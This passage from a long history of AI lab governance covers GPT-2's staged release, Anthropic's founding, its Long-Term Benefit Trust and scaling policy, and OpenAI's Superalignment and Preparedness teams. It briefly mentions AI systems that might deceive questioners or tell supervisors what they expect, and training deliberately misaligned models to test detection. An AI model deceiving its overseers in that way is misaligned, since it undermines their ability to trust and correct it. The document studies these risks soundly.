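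Leahy's case shows that such a norm can work, since he was under no obligation to OpenAI but held back once he had heard the argument. The other case shows the norm's main weakness, which is that once one group publishes a model, everyone else's restraint protects very little. Researchers still had about six months to study detection before a comparable model was public, so replication doesn't prove that the delay was useless.

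OpenAI made its decision without knowing how close anyone else was to replicating GPT-2. Brundage said in February that he might have chosen differently had he known that another lab was about to release a model 100 times larger. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that they had largely failed to find out how far replication efforts had got, because researchers keep unpublished work private. They recommended better communication between labs, a shared way of weighing the risks and benefits of publishing, and a single vetting process that would give outside researchers access to several models.

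### The 2025 dispute over what GPT-2 had meant

OpenAI returned to the episode in a March 2025 post, "How we think about safety and alignment". The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it had practised by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave GPT-2 as its example. OpenAI now expected gradual progress and preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching how people use it and improving the safeguards.

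Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that the GPT-2 release was itself iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden leap. His larger worry was that the post set up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would keep releasing systems unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

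The 2019 interview supports Brundage on the point about sudden leaps. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, he told 80,000 Hours that there was growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world", and criticised the idea that AI would be unimportant until it suddenly became a huge deal. But OpenAI's account also has some basis. Clark described the release as an experiment in an area where lives weren't at risk, and in November OpenAI presented it as a test case for developers of more powerful models. The team was rehearsing for later releases, which a lab can sensibly do even if it expects gradual progress.

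Whether the caution was excessive is harder to judge. Nobody found serious misuse, and researchers had to wait nine months for the full model, but the team couldn't see what the most capable attackers were doing. The warnings look exaggerated in hindsight because GPT-2 was weak by later standards, but the team didn't know that when it had to decide.

Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. The four versions of GPT-2 came fairly close to that. A new flagship model may differ much more from the one before it, which would make experience with the old one a poorer guide.

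### Access without the model

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers and receive a reply without getting a copy of the model. OpenAI can therefore watch for misuse, cut off a customer and change the safeguards later, which it could not do with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

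Seven months earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had called a public API for generating text at scale a substantial threat, because its ease of use would help unskilled attackers. OpenAI could reduce that danger by vetting and monitoring its customers. But outside researchers now had less access than the GPT-2 release had eventually given them, since they could query the model but not inspect or modify it. OpenAI could also charge for every use, whereas in 2019 it had lost goodwill by withholding a model and earned nothing directly from doing so. With an API, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to keep a model private, so withholding one became weaker evidence of caution.

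Others adopted parts of the GPT-2 approach. In 2019 the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, gave researchers early access and released it in stages. The software company Salesforce published an analysis of social effects alongside its own model that year. OpenAI also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits. In 2021 the Partnership recommended that researchers disclose the possible harms of their work and that conferences consider them in peer review.

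*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as one of several options, with no standard timetable. It also describes how one failed in 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the model itself, and someone leaked the model 12 days after the service began. This kind of staged release needs good security because a leak can end it at any time.

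In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own computers and often give access to selected customers first. The stages now usually determine who may use a model and with which safeguards, rather than how large a version the public can download. The GPT-2 team's idea of releasing in stages is still in use, but companies do not agree on what to withhold, and some still publish powerful models for anyone to modify.

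### Claims that outsiders can check

During the GPT-2 release, outsiders had to trust OpenAI about a good deal, including how well the full model wrote and how thoroughly it had looked for misuse. Brundage was already working on this problem. In February 2019 he told 80,000 Hours that the policy team would hold a workshop that April on building trust between developers, and he grouped the possible tools into institutions, software and hardware.

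In April 2020, Brundage and nearly 60 co-authors from companies, universities and nonprofits published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report organised around the same three groups. They argued that statements of principle weren't enough, and that developers should make verifiable claims, specific enough for other people to test against evidence. "An outside team spent a month trying to make this model produce malicious code, and here are its results" is much closer to such a claim than "We take safety seriously", which is too vague to test.

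The institutional proposals included third-party audits, deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults, payments to outsiders who discover bias or safety problems, and a shared record of accidents. For software, the report recommended logs that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did, better methods for explaining its decisions, and ways to protect private data during training. The hardware proposals included secure chips and precise measurement of the computing power used in a project. The report also recommended that governments pay for more computing power for academics, who otherwise couldn't test companies' claims about very large models.

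These tools could help with the problem of trust that Askell and Brundage described in their work on AI races. But an auditor may learn trade secrets, and a published test can help an attacker. The report only made recommendations, so a lab could adopt the easy ones and ignore the rest. Attack exercises became common at large labs within a few years, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not pledge to let outside evaluators work inside their companies until September 2026.

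## The 2020 departures from OpenAI and the structure of Anthropic

About six months after GPT-3 went on sale, several of the people behind it left OpenAI to start a competitor. OpenAI had changed a good deal since 2015, when its founders saw no need to earn a financial return. Larger models needed more computing power than donors were likely to pay for, and a charity can't sell shares, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control.

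OpenAI called its for-profit arm a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If an investor put in $10 million with a cap of 20 times and the stake earned $500 million, the investor would keep $200 million and the nonprofit would get $300 million. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously successful, and until then its investors had the same interest in fast growth as shareholders in any other company.

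When Microsoft negotiated its $1 billion investment in OpenAI, Dario Amodei's main safety demand concerned the assist clause, OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and start helping it. As the deal was closing, he found out that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. The magazine had more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI.

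If the notes are right, OpenAI was making a public promise while an investor had a private right to stop it from keeping that promise. The notes are one side's record of a dispute, and the man who wrote them now runs a competitor. But he wrote them at the time, and their claim about the veto is specific enough that OpenAI or Microsoft could rebut it by publishing the contract.

### Why Amodei's group left

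In late 2020 Amodei, by then OpenAI's vice-president for research, resigned with six senior colleagues and founded Anthropic with them early the next year. The six were Chris Olah, who had helped write *Concrete Problems*; Tom Brown, who had worked on learning from human preferences; Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director; Amodei's sister Daniela; Jared Kaplan; and Sam McCandlish. Seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME.

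Amodei has been guarded in public about his reasons for leaving. He told Perrigo that "it all comes down to trust", and that he and his co-founders had the same values and mission. When Perrigo asked whether this meant he hadn't trusted others at OpenAI, he declined to comment. One unnamed source who had spoken to Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted both Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Amodei's private notes support that source. In one, quoted by Tech Brew, he wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

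The Wall Street Journal reporters Keach Hagey and Berber Jin gave a longer account in a 2026 article, which To Vima republished. The details below rest on their interviews with current and former staff of both companies and people close to the leaders, none of whom they named.

In 2017 Musk asked for a list of what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 staff. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei considered selling it to Russia and China tantamount to treason, and thought about quitting.

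Musk left early in 2018. Amodei agreed to stay as long as Brockman and Ilya Sutskever weren't in charge, and Altman accepted the condition. Amodei later learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt the two promises conflicted.

The next quarrel was over the language models. Brockman wanted to work on them, but Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were both senior in that work, refused to let him. Dario also resented how little credit he got. In 2018 he was angry to discover that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told him. When Dario became vice-president in 2019, Altman promised the board that he would receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Dario in turn agreed not to disparage projects that other people wanted to pursue.

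Within months Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, but when Daniela Amodei called her in, the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. Late in 2020 he went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board if he did, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

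Much of this was an ordinary struggle over status, but it was hard to separate from safety. Whoever ran the language project had a large say in how quickly OpenAI built bigger models, and reporting to the board would have let Amodei raise a safety concern without going through Altman. But the Journal doesn't describe any particular model that Amodei wanted to hold back and Altman insisted on releasing. There is much stronger evidence that trust broke down than that a single argument about safety was decisive.

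### A company with a public purpose

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo about two kinds of AI company. Market companies would hope to improve the world by selling useful products, while public-good companies would do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

Anthropic's backers included Jaan Tallinn, who had also invested in DeepMind, and Dustin Moskovitz, who had given money to OpenAI. The largest early investment, $500 million, came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange later collapsed in a fraud. All three had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through careful reasoning about evidence. Its members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the Amodeis had never called themselves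 effective altruists but were sympathetic to some of the movement's ideas.

The founders made Anthropic a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public.

Several teams at Anthropic work on safety, including one for alignment. Olah's interpretability team studies what happens inside a model, because a system capable of deception might give reassuring answers to anyone who only questioned it. In 2024 the team identified millions of "features", patterns of activity that each stood for a concept, in a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers could change Claude's behaviour by turning features on or off. Red-team staff attack models to find dangerous abilities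 and weak safeguards, and societal-impacts researchers study how AI affects its users. Clark led the policy team.

Anthropic's safety teams study the models that other staff train, and those staff rely on the safety teams for test results and safeguards. For example, safety staff developed classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and Claude's replies, so that Anthropic could release stronger models under its own rules. A safety team can recommend delaying a model, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

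In 2026 Anthropic began to extend safety work further into the training process. One of its published goals was to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. If that works, safety staff will be able to examine how colleagues build a model as well as how the finished model behaves.

Anthropic had about 50 employees in 2022, 500 in 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Amodei's 75–25 mix was never precise enough to check, but the market side has become very large.

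### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The founders wanted some directors to answer to people with no money in the company. They wrote an early version of the idea into their first investment documents in 2021, and by 2023 had developed it into the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic called it an experiment that it wasn't yet ready to recommend to others. It works like this:

1. The trust holds its own class of stock, Class T. The stock has almost no financial value and exists to let the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.
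2. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, hold no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic.
3. The number of directors they elect rose in stages, according to dates and the amount of money Anthropic had raised. They were to elect a majority within four years.
4. Anthropic has to notify the trustees before certain actions that could significantly change the company. This gives them a warning but not a veto.
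5. The trustees can agree changes to the arrangement with the board or with the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers who designed the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the last provision protected stockholders if the experiment went wrong, and that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

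The first trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who led global health and development charities; Zach Robinson, interim head of an effective altruist organisation; and Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on OpenAI's first safety team. Later trustees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law, governance and international affairs. Shah was still chair in October 2026. Of these seven trustees, only Christiano had made his career in alignment research.

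The trust's main power is to elect members of Anthropic's board. In 2024 Perrigo reported that it could elect one of five directors and that this would rise to three by November. Its appointees became a majority only in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. This was within Anthropic's own four-year limit, but for more than a year the trustees either lacked a power that Perrigo had expected them to have or left a seat unfilled.

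### The founders' share

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States, on 26 October 2026. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. The filing set out five classes of stock, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes:

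| Class | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | General matters, with one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| F | A company that the seven founders control | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of a majority of directors |

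Class F has a single share. The seven founders, with one vote each, decide by majority how to use it (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Four founders who agree can therefore outvote every public investor, both on general matters and in electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks, but it doesn't protect anyone from the founders, who also have money at stake. The company's leaders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. Amodei held about 245 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the fifth he didn't pledge was still worth around $5.5 billion at the first day's opening price.

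The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it and replace any who weren't. According to the filing, his sister, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, is also on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires that committee's members to be independent, but it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but its power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

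The oldest criticism of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is that stockholders can overrule it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic hadn't published the terms, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

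The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. If he is right, outside investors are less of a threat to the trustees than before, but the trustees remain weak against the people they are supposed to oversee. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership partly supports that view, although trustees can seek expert advice without being machine learning researchers themselves.

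### Thresholds, and the people who apply them

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, a lab publishes rules that tie its safeguards to the dangerous capabilities it measures in its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months.

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a capability threshold, and to pause if it couldn't do so in time. One threshold concerned help with weapons. In the present version, a model meets this threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The matching safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft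 of the model.

Anthropic defined the lower safety levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more about those systems. This was sensible in 2023, but it meant the company had promised to meet standards it hadn't yet written.

The Responsible Scaling Officer runs Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) day to day. The officer approves decisions about training and release, checks large contracts, settles questions of interpretation and makes sure the work has enough resources. Under the policy, in-house experts write a report on the risks and other staff look for faults in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the report is adequate and whether the company can go ahead. The board and the trust receive the report, the internal criticism and the decision afterwards.

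Under the original plan, the board would have approved the tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024 because the best tests changed too often. The board must still approve any change to the policy itself, after consulting the trustees.

Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a director. The board hears about all reports every quarter. Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. In early 2026 it created a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

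The first review of the policy, in October 2024, found several lapses. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, a minor lapse. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step, which can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic (2026), in its running history of the policy, says it thought the risk was low and now tracks such gaps.

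ASL-3 was the policy's first big test. Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025, before it was certain that its models had crossed the threshold. In the same month it narrowed the security standard so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have reflected a reasonable judgement about what the company could defend against, but it also made the standard easier to meet.

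### What Version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the earlier versions set out the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and committed Anthropic to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind.

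Version 3.0 contains no such general promise. Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and commits itself only to the first group. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a significant lead and clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a comparable model. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched.

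Neither covers a close race with a careless rival. In that case, a promise to delay would disadvantage Anthropic the most, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that the danger is also greatest. Anthropic later added a sentence saying it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that without a policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and better models had appeared by the time it ended. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers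 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited stronger competition and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider (Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

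These are serious difficulties, but most of them were foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic already had competitors then, and a binding promise was meant to hold even when it became hard to keep. Still, it would have been worse to keep the promise in name only by defining ASL-4 so loosely that any model could comply. Anthropic says it considered redefining the higher levels in this way and decided against it. It also made the change openly, before it had reached those levels.

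The company took on some new duties in exchange. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it will grade itself on. It must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April it gave the trustees the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

One new rule could give the trust a veto. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, both the board and the trustees must approve the risk report. However, the trustees only have to be consulted about changes to the policy, so the board could remove this rule without their agreement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had basically replaced firm barriers to release with arguments that the company itself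 finds reasonable.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful lab could improve its competitors' practices by competing with them, an idea they called a "race to the top". The lab would adopt a safeguard, show that it was affordable, and pressure other companies to match it. Governments could then turn the shared practice into law. Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money".

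Anthropic's strategy requires its models to be among the most capable. Few customers or officials would care about the safety rules of a company with a weak model, and Amodei argued that researchers had to build powerful systems to find out how dangerous they were. He had used the same reasoning at OpenAI to support keeping safety researchers in a leading lab, and he now applied it to a whole company.

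There is some evidence that it worked. Some competitors published similar policies and adopted classifiers like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Laws in California and New York now require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic claims some credit for this, and thezvi, a critic of Version 3.0, agrees that Anthropic got OpenAI and DeepMind to write their frameworks. But written frameworks are the easiest part of safety to copy. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Perrigo that such voluntary processes "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments should set the thresholds. Any competitors that follow Anthropic's lead may also loosen their rules when it does.

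The main objection to founding Anthropic is that another leading lab speeds up the AI race. Christiano had warned in 2018 that agreements would be harder to reach with more developers. By March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public, which gave competitors an obvious reason to hurry. Some critics also point to earlier work by members of the founding group, who helped discover the scaling laws by which models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and led the work on GPT-3.

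Amodei's best reply is his decision in the summer of 2022 not to release the first Claude. Anthropic had finished training it, but he chose to keep testing it because he didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which makes it hard to dismiss his concern as marketing. It also shows that the founders didn't start the commercial race, at least not while they were at Anthropic. But the race began anyway, and Anthropic joined it. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right to wait, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

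His supporters can also argue that the frontier would exist without Anthropic, and that it is better to have careful people there. The mathematical model of AI races doesn't settle this, because in its simplest version another hostile team adds to the risk, but every team responds to the same incentives. Anthropic claims that one unusually careful team can change the incentives for the others. That depends on how much customers and governments reward safety, and by the company's own account governments have been slow to do so.

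Hostility between teams makes outcomes worse in the same model, and the split at OpenAI created a lot of hostility. In 2017 Amodei had hoped that friendships between people at different labs would help them settle disagreements. By early 2026 he had compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies, according to To Vima. When technology leaders joined hands on a stage in New Delhi in February 2026, he and Altman touched elbows instead. Despite the feud, Altman supported Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow development at the frontier.

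That call is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commercial position. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Yet thezvi reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors who bought shares on those terms have reason to expect Anthropic to move quickly.

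On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it wouldn't give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This sounds closer to the 2023 pledge than to Version 3.0. He didn't say who would judge whether that confidence was justified, or whether the promise would hold if a less careful competitor were a few weeks behind.

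## Special-purpose safety teams at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's founders wanted safety to shape the whole company, whereas OpenAI, which they had left, gave much of its safety work to specialised teams. By the end of 2023 it had three. Safety Systems dealt with products already in use, such as ChatGPT. Preparedness tested whether new models could help someone cause a catastrophe. Superalignment looked for ways to control future systems much smarter than people.

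Aleksander Madry, the computer scientist who led Preparedness, divided the work by who might do the harm. In his December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he said Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, Superalignment about bad AI, and Preparedness about bad people doing bad things with AI. His description of Preparedness sounds a lot like the job of Safety Systems. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) divided the work more clearly, by time. Safety Systems handled the current tools, Preparedness the most powerful models as OpenAI built and released them, and Superalignment whatever came later. Preparedness had four people, including Madry, who expected it to grow to 15 or 20, about the size of the other two teams.

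Separate teams let researchers study long-term risks without having to fix the current chatbot. But executives could also cut or close such a team without delaying a product.

### The promise to Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who had worked on learning from human preferences at DeepMind. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that nobody had a way to control it. Sutskever and Leike expected OpenAI's existing alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to fail once AI systems did things that people couldn't judge.

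They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at the work as a person, and then run it on a large scale with a great deal of computing power. First they would train it on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, using other AI systems to help check the answers. Then they would search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, they would train some misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and said a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers.

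OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The commitment was unusual because it gave a number, but outsiders couldn't easily check it. The promise covered a fixed amount, which OpenAI later described as a fifth of what it had secured by June 2023. If the company's computing power tripled, that amount would be less than 7% of the new total.

OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the computing power over the four years. One person familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most in the fourth year. The announcement dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many others to contribute, so it could arguably have counted their work toward the commitment too.

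### A weak model teaching a strong one

The team published its best-known experiment in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. No superhuman system was available, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

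For each task, they did three things:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained the same large model on correct answers instead, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The student could learn to copy the supervisor, including its mistakes. But a large model has already learned a lot from its original training, and the labels may be enough for it to identify the task. It could then do the task better than its supervisor.

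The researchers measured this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S the student's and C the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers, then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right and the large model could get 90%. A student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

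The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
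| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each a little larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preference labels |

The reward for confidence let the student give different answers from its supervisor. The reward raised the typical recovery on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. With this method, GPT-4 did nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on these questions, although its supervisor was only about as good as GPT-2.

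The third task is the most relevant to OpenAI's own products, because RLHF, the company's main alignment method, depends on such predictions. It also had the worst results. Burns and colleagues, who were safety researchers at OpenAI, concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also reported signs that student models were copying their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned those mistakes. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did.

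The researchers acknowledged that the comparison with people supervising superhuman AI is imperfect. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, but a superhuman system might have no such examples. It might also be much better at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and so more likely to give that answer instead of the true one. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in real products.

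*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, fits these results and traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to perform well on new examples, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and developers must avoid training the student on the supervisor's labels for too long. For superalignment, this means a better training method can't fully make up for human supervisors' errors of judgment.

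### The Preparedness team and its framework

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. It also offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas about how someone might misuse its models. The winning ideas included causing a financial crisis, interfering with patients' medicine and disrupting flight paths. About 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, such as radicalising people online.

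The *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December, describes his aim of replacing hypothetical scenarios with measurements. Twelve days later OpenAI published its frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which covers four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every area, both with and without safeguards.

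A model reached the medium level for weapons if it significantly helped experts. It reached the high level if it helped someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, and the critical level if it helped anyone at all. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Restricting a model to trusted customers could count as a safeguard, so a high-risk model might still reach some users. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

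The framework also set out who decides:

- Preparedness sends a monthly report to a Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board.
- The advisory group assesses the evidence and recommends what to do.
- The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision.
- The board can reverse it.

The chief executive could decide without waiting for the advisory group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appointed. At Madry's talk, someone pointed out that a group made up only of OpenAI staff was bound to be a biased selection. Madry agreed that people with similar experience are prone to groupthink, and said the group would also get information from outside. Under the framework, the advisory group would decide how often independent auditors checked the tests, though the chief executive or the board could also ask for an audit.

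OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, now concentrates on severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By December the company needed a new head of Preparedness, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the person would work inside Safety Systems. The division into three teams had therefore largely ended before OpenAI made further changes in 2026.

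### The board dismisses Altman

The last safeguard in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was the board's power to overrule the chief executive. A month before OpenAI published the framework, the board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was reinstated within days.

OpenAI was still a nonprofit that controlled a company. Its six directors answered to no shareholders, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of them (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Sam Altman. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he quit as OpenAI's president, according to the Daily Journal. The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

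Some of the doubts about Altman came from his closest colleagues. Fortune (2025) relays Karen Hao's reporting that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told staff she didn't feel comfortable about Altman leading them to AGI. Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button". Altman had criticised Toner for co-writing a paper on AI safety that was implicitly critical of OpenAI.

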